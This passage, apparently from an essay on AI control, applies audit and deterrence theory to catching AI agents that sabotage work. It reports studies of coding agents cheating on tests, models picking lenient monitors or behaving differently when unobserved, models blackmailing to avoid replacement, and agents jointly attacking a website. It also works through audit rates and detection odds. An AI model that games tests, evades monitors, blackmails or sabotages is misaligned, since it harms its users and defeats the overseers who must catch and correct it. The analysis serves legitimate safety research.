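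Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed the income that employers and banks reported directly to the authority, where evasion was already close to zero because the independent records made it easy to detect. The same approach could help with AI, since a complete log that the AI can't alter makes each audit more likely to catch an attempt. Raising d from 0.5 to 1 halves both the attempt rate and the audit rate in equilibrium.

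Guaranteeing an audit doesn't always prevent wrongdoing. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, but a good deal of money still disappeared. Officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to treat as a violation. The formula predicts such a partial effect when auditors miss much of the wrongdoing or the penalty is weak.

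The evidence on harsher penalties is less clear. Tsebelis quotes a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters crime. Tsebelis takes this as indirect support for his theory, though poor data could also explain the finding.

These results don't transfer directly to AI. A taxpayer keeps the money from a false return and personally pays the fine if caught, and the researchers could assume that people wanted to avoid paying. Applying the results to an AI would require separate evidence that it benefits from sabotage, that the penalty falls on it, and that it wants to avoid that penalty.

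### Whether current models behave like players

Some models weigh stated penalties, but not as deterrence theory predicts. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) used 12 language models as purchasing agents for an imaginary company. The agents chose between ordinary suppliers and environmentally certified ones that cost nearly twice as much. When the prompt stated only that a regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the 12 models always complied. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B.

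Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A small penalty can look like a fee for breaking the rule. But some models also ignored a large penalty. When the prompt described the rule as optional but a $7,200 fine as likely, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time. The company would have paid these fines, so the experiment tests how a model weighs its employer's costs and provides little evidence about whether the model is deterred by consequences for itself.

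Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the effect of an audit more directly. They gave five models 20 coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the 600 trials, a note warned that a human auditor would review every file change. The note had no effect that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

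That isn't strong evidence against deterrence. Two of the models never cheated, so the note could make a difference only in the 360 trials with the other three, which cheated between 65% and 86% of the time. The note also mentioned no penalty, so L may have been close to zero even for an agent that believed it. A sentence saying that the instructions took priority over a contradictory test did eliminate cheating in all 280 further trials, which suggests that a company should make its rules clear before it relies on threats.

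Other work suggests that models do take account of scrutiny. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that most models preferred the most lenient option when they could choose who monitored them. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to recent AI incidents, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more candid when told that nobody was observing it. But the paper found no case that fits classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because it expects punishment. It also warns that penalties during training may teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

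It is also unclear whether shutdown is a loss to current models. Ozer and Nti threatened some of their agents with shutdown to put them under pressure, and this had no reliable effect on cheating either. They cite an earlier experiment in which models in a simulated workplace used blackmail when they faced replacement, so the answer may depend on the situation. A scheming model with long-term aims would lose its chance to pursue them if it were shut down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, and an agent like that might lose more from a failing mark than from being withdrawn after the test.

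The game also treats the AI as one player, although a company may run thousands of copies. Copies that all pursue the same aim have reason to care that one copy's attempt could end the others' chances, but a copy that cares only about its own task will ignore most of that loss. Suppose 100 copies would lose a total of 99 from withdrawal, and each counts only its own share of 0.99. With G at 1 and a detection rate of 0.5, even complete auditing would fall just short of deterring them.

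Copies don't always make the same choice either, since some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that acted alike may have been cooperating, but *Deviant Machines* cautions that similar programs may have reacted the same way to the same messages without cooperating.

There is so little evidence that current models react to the threat of being caught that a company would take a risk by cutting audits because its own response to a catch had become firmer. At a response probability of 0.9, cutting from 57,500 audits to the 22,200 needed for deterrence would save $7.1 million. But if the AI ignored the audits, the chance of catching a saboteur would fall from 95% to 67%, and the missed catches would cost the company almost $20 million in expected value.
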